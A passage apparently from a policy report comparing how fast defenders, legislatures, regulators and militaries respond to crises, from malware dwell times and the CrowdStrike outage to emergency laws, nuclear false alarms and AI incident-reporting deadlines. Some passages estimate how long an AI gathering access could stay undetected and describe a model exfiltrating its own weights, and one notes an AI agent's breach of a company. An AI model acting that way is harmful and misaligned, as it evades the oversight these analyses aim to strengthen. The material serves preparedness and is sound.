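In these cases, responders usually worked out within days what was happening, but governments took much longer to learn who was behind it. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for SolarWinds on 15 April 2021. It blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and it joined Britain in blaming the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, although Ukraine's security service had accused Russia within a week of the attack. Some of the delay was probably diplomatic, since a government may know the culprit long before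 it chooses to say so. A military has to identify the attacker before it can strike back, though a technician can unplug a server without knowing who the intruder is. If the intruder were an AI, responders might also need to know whose computers it was running on.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Security companies call the time between an intrusion and its discovery dwell time, which is the detection time for a single network. The best-known figure comes from Mandiant, a Google company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs at the victim's company.

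Mandiant's median dwell time was 416 days in 2011. It has fallen greatly since then, partly because detection has improved and partly because ransomware has become more common. Criminals who lock a company's files reveal themselves when they demand money, so more of these cases among Mandiant's clients lower the median even if nobody has become better at finding spies. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to having handled more intrusions in which the attackers had stayed hidden for a long time. In 52% of its 2025 cases, up from 43%, the victim found the first evidence itself. In the rest, someone outside told the victim.

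The sample leaves out organisations that hired another firm or could not afford one, probably including most small organisations. Most importantly, it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose defenders eventually find 60 of 100 intrusions, and find half of those 60 within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, but defenders would have found only 30 of the 100 intrusions in that time. If they eventually found only 40, most intrusions would never be found, and the published median could still be 14 days.

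Missing records lower the measured dwell time further. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days. Kutscher describes intrusions with dwell times of nearly 400 days, and by then such an organisation would no longer have the evidence of how or when the intruders got in. An investigator can then date the intrusion only from the oldest surviving trace.

For an AI trying to stay unnoticed while it gathered access, 122 days is a better starting estimate of detection time than 14, although it covers only spies who were caught.

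### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

Repair should be quicker than detection when the flaw is public and a fix exists. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and federal agencies must fix them. From 2021, agencies usually had two weeks to deal with a new entry. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced that system with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines according to risk (CISA, 2026).

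The shortest deadline, three days, applies to a flaw that meets all four of CISA's criteria, which include whether attackers are known to have exploited it and whether they can automate doing so. The agency must also check whether anyone has already used the flaw against it. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, part of the motive for the deadlines was AI's effect on how soon attackers can exploit a new flaw. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, so there is no record yet of how well they keep to them.

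Actual repair times are much longer. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, reports a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw from CISA's catalogue. It also reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The 43-day median therefore presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed, and the median for all of them would be longer. Figures like these generally come from scans of organisations' machines, so they miss forgotten equipment and organisations that never scan, where repairs are likely to be slower than average.

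CISA's directive binds only civilian federal agencies, and a three-day deadline helps only if a fix exists. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw, on average, seven days before the fix came out. At that average, an agency that installs a fix three days after its release will have been exposed for ten days. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months could make the average gap much larger, so the usual gap may be shorter than seven days, but in many cases attacks begin before defenders have a fix to install.

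The new system at least concentrates urgent repairs on a small share of flaws. When CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of its flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next routine upgrade.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update. Machines that loaded it crashed, and most crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it. This is close to the fastest reaction a large technical organisation could hope for, because nobody was hiding the fault, and the company knew what it had just sent out and had full authority over its own software.

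Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million had already crashed. A computer that cannot start usually cannot download a correction, so someone had to repair most of them individually, often in person and with a recovery key. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. On 25 July CrowdStrike's chief executive said more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online, and on 29 July the company put the figure at about 99%.

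The order therefore took 78 minutes, and most of the repair took about six days, over 100 times as long. The 97% figure overstates the recovery because CrowdStrike calculated it from all its Windows installations, including those that had never crashed.

The outage also shows how quickly a change can reach millions of computers when one company controls the update channel. A correct fix could spread just as fast. But after the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers, who now had good reason to test them, more control over when to accept them. A future emergency fix may therefore arrive a little later.

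### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography takes longer to replace than almost anything else in a computer. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a computer check who signed a message or program. Most of the internet uses two kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST began a competition in 2016 to find replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

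On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government "promptly" but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the discovery or the private consultations took.

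In July 2026 Anthropic announced an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. No working system depended on HAWK. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

Public agencies reacted to the undisclosed weaknesses within a few days of one another. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office revealed in a joint statement that companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use. According to the NSA statement, the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems that day to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for urgent action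 on 2 December. The next day, NIST (2026) told all organisations to accelerate their plans "aggressively".

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish within months, but the other target dates are years away.

| Who must switch | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| Most important US federal systems, for agreeing keys | 31 December 2030 |
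| UK organisations with high-value data, for their top priorities | 1 January 2031 |
| Most important US federal systems, for signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | After 2035 the old algorithms are forbidden |

The two federal dates and the last row predate the announcement. The federal dates come from the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). NIST published its timetable on 27 October, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports, and 37 days later it was reconsidering how long the old algorithms would remain adequate. Soghoian, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), expects a faster timetable soon. The British date did not move, and only the tone changed, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*.

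Even with a faster timetable, the switch will take far longer than the decision to make it. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms before it can replace them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarises the NSA's instructions, which begin with this inventory and also cover old equipment that nobody can update. A website can't drop an algorithm while its visitors' computers still need it. The earlier switch away from SHA-1, an algorithm for checking that data has not changed, has been slow. Researchers announced a serious weakness in it in February 2005, and NIST plans to finish retiring it at the end of 2030.

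The defenders were very lucky that NIST had already spent eight years preparing replacements to resist quantum computers, which do not yet exist at the necessary size, and that those replacements use different mathematics from the newly weakened algorithms. Without them, the response would have had to start with inventing and testing a new standard. Even a quick switch cannot protect messages once someone has copied them. In an advisory reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

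People who don't know the details can't say how much of this matters in the next year. As of 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken or break them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*). Soghoian collects people's guesses about the findings. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the warnings and that this was a strategic priority, not an emergency.

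Secrecy keeps the methods from attackers, which is a strong argument for it while most systems remain unprotected. But it also means thousands of technical staff must decide how urgently to act without knowing what they are defending against. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and takes down important systems, and the CrowdStrike outage suggests this fear is not exaggerated.

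### Which parts of the work AI speeds up

AI is helping both attackers and defenders. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also saw a "defenders' window", because AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Several signatories sell AI or security products, so they have an interest in both claims.

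Developers can try to extend that window by letting defenders use a model first. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This head start lasts only until another developer, or a thief, has a comparable model.

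The older records give little indication of how much attackers gain from AI. Mandiant found criminals using AI in 2025 but did not think it had directly caused that year's breaches, most of which came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Models improved a great deal in 2026, and no comparable set of investigations covers that year yet.

For defenders, AI shortens the stages that consist of reading and reasoning. It can look for flaws in old code, draft a fix, and sort through alarms at any hour. Checking its work is sometimes quick too. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) gives the example of the attack on HAWK, which anyone can test by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler results are harder to check, because even when a computer has verified a proof, a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it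 means, and there are few such experts.

AI can speed up only part of installing a fix, because so much of the time is spent waiting. Suppose an organisation takes 43 days to fix a flaw, with ten spent understanding the problem and preparing the fix, and 33 spent on testing, approval and waiting for a weekend when it can restart its machines. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall only to 34 days. This split is invented, and AI could also shorten some of the testing, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for approvals. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install fixes, the queue also grows, and organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than in 2024.

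## Legislative and regulatory records and how long laws and rules take

CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect Orion on the day the breach became public because Congress had given it that power years earlier. When nobody has the necessary power, a legislature has to create it, and a regulator often has to write detailed rules before anyone must obey. Legislatures have occasionally passed laws in days, but making laws and rules usually takes years.

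### Four laws passed in a hurry

The quickest of these laws, the Emergency Banking Act of 1933, helped to end a bank panic. On 14 February, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to stop one in Detroit from failing. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, describes how this frightened depositors across the country. In the four weeks to 8 March, the public's cash holdings rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March and the next day ordered the country's banks to close. Congress received the bill on 9 March. According to Financial History (2023), the House of Representatives considered it for less than two hours and the Senate for less than seven, and Roosevelt signed it at 8.30 that night.

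Congress could move so fast because the bill was already written. Greene notes in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* that Treasury staff had prepared it under the previous president, Herbert Hoover, and that many members had no chance to read it before they voted. Awalt, the acting supervisor of the national banks at the time, recalls in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* that outgoing and incoming officials worked side by side. Roosevelt had already closed the banks without waiting for Congress, relying on a 1917 wartime law that may not have covered the case. The new Act approved the closure retroactively.

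The Emergency Banking Act of 1933 took one day from when Congress received the bill, but 23 days from when Michigan closed its banks. Other fast laws also look much faster when counted from the bill's arrival in Congress than from the event that prompted them.

| Law | Starting event | Event to signature | Introduction to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | Michigan closes its banks, 14 February 1933 | 23 days | Same day |
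| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 days | 3 days |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | WHO's emergency declaration, 30 January 2020 | 55 days | 6 days |
| CARES Act (US) | WHO's emergency declaration, 30 January 2020 | 57 days | 8 days |

The PATRIOT Act gave American police and intelligence agencies wider surveillance powers. The three days in the table are counted from 23 October 2001, when the final bill was introduced, but earlier versions had been before Congress since the start of that month. A New York law professor recalls in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005) that many observers at the time saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that had failed repeatedly before the September 11 attacks. The Senate passed the bill by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, according to JURIST's *History and Inception of the USA PATRIOT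 Act*.

British officials also started from an existing draft. The draft *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is dated 21 January, nine days before WHO's declaration. A health department slide, DHSC's *Covid-19 Bill COBR Decisions Required*, shows that ministers agreed on 2 March to go ahead with an emergency bill and hoped to make it law by the end of the month. *Covid-19: Emergency Legislation* (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), a Cabinet Secretariat paper, reported on 9 March that the influenza draft had become the basis of the new bill. The food department wanted to add clauses it had drafted for a no-deal Brexit. The government introduced the bill on 19 March, Parliament passed it in four sitting days, and it became law on 25 March, six days ahead of the target.

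In one case, an Act of Parliament was quicker than an ordinary regulation. The government wanted retired NHS staff to return to work without losing pension payments. According to Hammond and Sweeney, officials had considered changing the pension rules by regulation, but that required a public consultation they could not finish by the week of 23 March, so they put the change in the bill.

The Senate majority leader introduced a first version of the CARES Act, a $2 trillion economic rescue package, on 19 March 2020. The US Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so the Senate put the negotiated text into an older, unrelated House tax bill, which a Federal Bar Association slide pack (2020) lists as the "vehicle". The Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, according to Crowell & Moring's *Summary of COVID-19 (Coronavirus) Stimulus Legislation* (2020), and the House agreed two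 days later. The CARES Act was the third coronavirus law that Congress passed that month.

### Why other urgent laws take years

Each of these laws followed an event nobody could miss. Each also built on a draft, older proposals or at least an existing bill, and the main parties agreed that something had to pass. Healthwatch's *What is in the Government's coronavirus (COVID-19) bill?* (2020) reported that opposition parties in Britain had been involved in drawing up the bill, so people expected it to pass quickly. Even a severe crisis doesn't guarantee agreement. In September 2008 the financial system was visibly failing and the US Treasury had a bank rescue plan ready, but the House voted the bill down. It passed a revised version four days later, after a fall of about 7% in the Dow Jones share index had changed some members' minds.

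These conditions do not guarantee speed, however. The discovery of the SolarWinds breach was front-page news, and members of both parties wanted companies to report serious intrusions to the government. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which calls for reports within 72 hours of an incident, became law on 15 March 2022, 457 days after the discovery. Companies still did not have to report anything, because the Act left CISA to write the rules. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026, which would have been almost five and a half years after the discovery.

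One likely reason for the difference is that nobody needed the missing law to deal with SolarWinds itself. In 1933 the banks were shut, and depositors might have emptied them as soon as they reopened, so Congress had only a few days to act. A law about reporting future breaches had no such deadline.

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, had no triggering event. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force 1,198 days later, on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT was released 19 months into that period. The original proposal divided systems by the risk of their uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on.

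The Act's duties start in stages, and an amendment in 2026 put some of them back.

| Duty or power | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure that a person is dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
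| Duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the postponements, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gives the date for enforcement powers. The last duties will therefore start more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act. The amendment moved much faster than the Act had. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the European Parliament adopted it in June 2026, only weeks before the old August deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendment achieved little beyond extra time because it kept what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems.

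The AI Act took about twice as long as a typical EU law. In the 2014–2019 parliamentary term, nearly nine in ten EU laws passed at first reading, the shortest form of the procedure, and these took about 18 months on average from proposal to signature. In the United States, most bills never pass. About 15,000 bills were introduced in the 2021–2023 Congress, and roughly 360 became law. That proportion somewhat understates how many proposals become law, because Congress often folds several bills into one large one, as it did with the law on reporting cyber incidents. But an average time for only the bills that pass would make Congress look faster than it is, because it would leave out all the bills that lapsed.

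### Rules that take longer than laws

The longest systematic record suggests that a regulator with a legal mandate is no better placed than a legislature to act quickly, at least for permanent rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards for most American workplaces. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, to get from the first public sign that it was working on a standard to the final rule. The shortest took 15 months, and the longest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years.

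Much of this time goes into building a case that will survive in court. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each affected industry, which usually means visiting workplaces whose owners are free to refuse. If it wants to survey employers, it needs at least a year to prepare the survey and get it approved. OSHA then publishes a proposed rule, and the final rule follows an average of 39 months later.

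Deadlines set by Congress or the courts seem to speed up rulemaking. GAO found that the nine standards with such deadlines took 55 months on average, which implies that the other 49 averaged about 100 months. But for at least three of the nine, Congress had also waived some of the usual steps, such as inviting public comment, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference.

The 93-month average probably understates how long a new standard will take, for the same reason that Mandiant's dwell times are too low. It covers only standards that OSHA finished. OSHA began work on a standard for silica dust, which damages the lungs, in 1997. The standard was still unfinished when GAO reported in 2012, and OSHA issued it in 2016.

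Emergency powers can be quick to use, but they may fail when someone challenges them. OSHA can skip most of the usual rulemaking procedure by issuing an emergency temporary standard. GAO reported that the agency had not done so since 1983 because it found the legal burden of proof so hard to meet. OSHA used the power again during the pandemic. In November 2021, two months after the president announced the plan, it told large employers to require vaccination or regular tests. The Supreme Court blocked the order in January 2022.

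### The Boeing 737 MAX

Emergency orders about a particular product or company can be far quicker than rules for a whole industry. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying but required airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals for when a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its own nose down.

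The second crash came on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents. The agency was the last major regulator to act, although it had certified the aircraft and was closest to its manufacturer.

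| Starting point | Days to the US grounding |
|---|---|
| First crash | 135 |
| Second crash | 3 |

The FAA had the same legal power after both crashes. In an internal analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee later made public, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its decades in service. The FAA judged that new instructions for pilots would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing changed the software. Of the four stages, recognition was mostly complete within weeks of the first crash, and the remaining delay was decision time.

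China and the EU grounded the plane because the two crashes looked similar, while the FAA waited for data connecting them. Waiting for data is reasonable when a mistaken grounding would cost airlines a great deal and the evidence may arrive within days. The FAA waited two days and, as far as anyone knows, nobody died as a result, but waiting after the first crash allowed a second that killed 157 people. A precautionary rule like the one the Independent Panel proposed for new respiratory diseases would reverse the FAA's burden of proof.

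### The closure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many American technology companies, announced on the evening of 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the following morning had asked to withdraw roughly $100 billion more. California's regulator closed the bank that morning, less than two days after the announcement, and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge of it.

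The FDIC could take over so quickly because it had dealt with more than 500 failed banks since the start of 2008. The closure came too late to save Silicon Valley Bank, which had already run out of cash by the end of 9 March, but regulators could still prevent a run on other banks. On Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used an exception in a 1991 law to guarantee all deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit. Customers could access their money on Monday.

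In 1933, the first banks reopened under Roosevelt 27 days after Michigan closed its banks. The response in 2023 was faster, with depositors guaranteed and able to reach their money five days after Silicon Valley Bank announced its losses. The 1933 crisis was larger, having closed banks in every state rather than starting with a single bank, but officials in 2023 also did not need Congress to act.

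Officials responded to Silicon Valley Bank's failure over a weekend, but they had been slow to act in the years before it. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses but had not made it correct them. As with the 737 MAX, officials used their existing powers only after the damage was visible to everyone.

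### Whether fast laws are bad laws

The four fast laws are poor evidence of how long an emergency law usually takes, because people remember them partly for their speed. The table omits emergencies after which a legislature argued for a year and then passed nothing. The cases show that a legislature can act in days and suggest what helps it do so, but the chance that it will may be quite small.

Passing laws quickly can also produce bad ones. Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009) found that members of Congress barely had access to the final text before they voted. According to *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I*, neither Congress nor the administration investigated or debated the measures systematically. The National Security Agency later used one section of the Act to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Congress ended that programme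 only in 2015, after a leak revealed it.

The Coronavirus Act drew milder complaints. According to Sinclair, a House of Lords committee pointed out that the bill did not expressly tie some of its powers to the outbreak. She also contrasts the Act's two-year life with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which the government must renew emergency powers about once a month. In the few days they had, MPs added a vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. Konstadinides and Marsons (2020), in *Covid-19 and its impact on the constitutional relationship between Government and Parliament*, accept that a fast law need not be a bad one, but they worry about how little time Parliament had to examine this one.

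Sometimes a rushed law works well. The Dow Jones index rose by 15.34% on 15 March 1933, and by the end of the month the public had put about two-thirds of its hoarded cash back in the banks. Officials could not have properly examined thousands of banks in a week. Silber thinks people trusted the reopened banks because the Act let the Federal Reserve supply them with unlimited currency, which in effect guaranteed every deposit. The economists Temin and Wigmore attribute more of the recovery in share prices to the later fall in the dollar. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump on 15 March, and the timing of that jump and of the returning cash favours his account.

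The same trade-off between speed and durability may appear in GAO's workplace data. The fastest of the 58 standards took 15 months and updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, but a court later threw it out entirely. However, Congress also cancelled a repetitive strain injury standard that had taken more than eight years, so a slow procedure doesn't guarantee that a standard will last.

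A government can avoid much of the trade-off by using powers that a legislature granted before the emergency. Parliament's speed in March 2020 did not affect the date of England's lockdown, because ministers imposed it under a public health law from 1984. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* notes that the government never used the new Act to close businesses or ban gatherings in England. It had already used the 1984 law in February. *Coronavirus Bill* (Balogun, Rough and colleagues, 2020) describes regulations of 10 February that let health officials in England detain people who might be infected. The regulations took effect immediately, and the House of Lords debated and approved them four weeks later. The time needed to pass a law therefore cannot explain the 53 days between WHO's declaration and the lockdown.

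Standing powers help only if the people who drafted them foresaw roughly the right emergency, which is harder for AI than for disease or banking. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that waiting for clear evidence will be inadequate for many AI risks because countermeasures take time to develop. It recommends contingency plans for particular scenarios so that officials can change policy faster. Adding a draft bill to such plans would take little work. The influenza draft saved British officials weeks of work even though it was written for a different disease.

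### How soon AI developers must report an incident

Laws on AI incidents now limit how long a developer may wait before telling the authorities. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main ones: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that makers of the most capable models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

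| Rule | What the developer must report | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
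| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Published in July 2025, voluntary |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |

All these time limits start when the developer learns of the incident, or decides that one has occurred, so the time taken to detect it is additional. The five-day limit matters most for loss of control. Under the Code, a model commits a serious cybersecurity breach if it copies its own parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, out of its developer's computers. If the number of copies then doubled every day, there would be 32 times as many when the report was due five days later, compared with twice as many under a 24-hour rule. A developer may report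 sooner, and would have good reason to if it wanted help.

No US federal law sets such a limit. Axios' *Scoop* reported in September 2026 that the White House's new framework for overseeing advanced models also lacked a process for public incident reports, and that the state laws did not cover an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The legal definition of an incident can therefore matter more than the length of the deadline.

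*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a wider definition of "incident". Before releasing an advanced system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risks, such as a large cyberattack or loss of control. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the system and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

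Ortega models the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where near-misses also count. Including near-misses would produce more reports, and an agency with few technical staff might take longer to find the important ones. The proposal also covers only systems released to the public, so a model that began to misbehave before its release would not trigger a report, though Ortega suggests that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use internally.

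## Military and automatic-safeguard records of responses within minutes

California gives AI developers 24 hours to report the most dangerous kind of incident. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, so during the Cold War the American military built a system meant to get from detection to a president's decision in less time. Stock exchanges, nuclear reactors and power grids have safeguards that act within seconds, before anyone makes a decision.

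### Nuclear warning and its false alarms

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars on the ground then track the missile. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers can check the satellite and radar signals against each other. If anything looks odd, the duty officers at four command posts hold a conference call. If the head of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, sees a possible threat, a second call brings in more senior people, who can order first steps to protect the forces. A third call brings in the president.

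The officers held 78 first-level calls about possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, but an older system for detecting missiles launched from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. That is a planning figure, and since no president has had to make the decision, nobody knows whether one could make it well in that time.

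On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning displays. The test data appeared for three minutes, but according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, though the president was not aboard. Eight minutes would have left some time to respond to missiles from Soviet territory, but missiles from a nearby submarine might have landed by then.

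Another serious alarm came early on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip put the number 2 at random into messages that normally reported zero missiles. About two minutes after the first false display, the controller at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts were seeing different attacks. But the alarm lasted about half an hour. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a second-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and the checklist for that conference included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Three days later, engineers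 deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

At least one alarm nearly reached the president. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was asleep when his military assistant, William Odom, called to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200 in a second call. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the calls. On another night, Odom faced a similar alarm about a missile that a submarine had supposedly launched off Oregon. He said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

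In the best-known Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm.

The best argument for leaving the decision to people is that they caught every one of these errors. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The alarms also show only how the military responds to a false alarm, because there has never been a real attack to compare them with.

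Upgrading the warning system took far longer than the officers took to react. Hart and Goldwater found that an upgrade typically took five to seven years from concept to use, because the military had to buy the system's computers under the same procedures it used for payroll machines.

### Air defence on 11 September 2001

The US government's 9/11 Commission used tapes and radar data to reconstruct what happened after hijackers took over American Airlines Flight 11, the first of four planes seized that day.

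| Time (a.m.) | Event | Minutes after the likely hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| 8.14 | Last routine radio contact; hijacking likely | 0 |
| 8.25 | Air traffic controllers in Boston know it is a hijacking | 11 |
| 8.38 | Boston reaches the military | 24 |
| 8.46 | Two fighters receive the order to take off | 32 |
| 8.46 | The aircraft hits the World Trade Center | 32 |
| 8.53 | The fighters are airborne | 39 |
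| 9.25 | The fighters arrive over Manhattan | 71 |

The military learned that Flight 11 had been hijacked nine minutes before it crashed, and took 47 minutes from that warning to get fighters over New York. Some of the delay arose because the fighters took off without a target. The hijackers had turned off the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, and air defence staff were still searching their radar screens for the plane when they heard, shortly after 8.50, that a plane had hit the World Trade Center. The fighters flew to military airspace off Long Island and circled there until 9.13.

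If Boston had called at 8.25 and the fighters had flown straight to New York, they would have arrived at about 8.56. This allows the same eight minutes to get the order and seven to take off, plus about 16 minutes to cover the 153 miles. They would have arrived ten minutes after the first aircraft hit and seven minutes before the second, but the pilots would still have had no permission to shoot.

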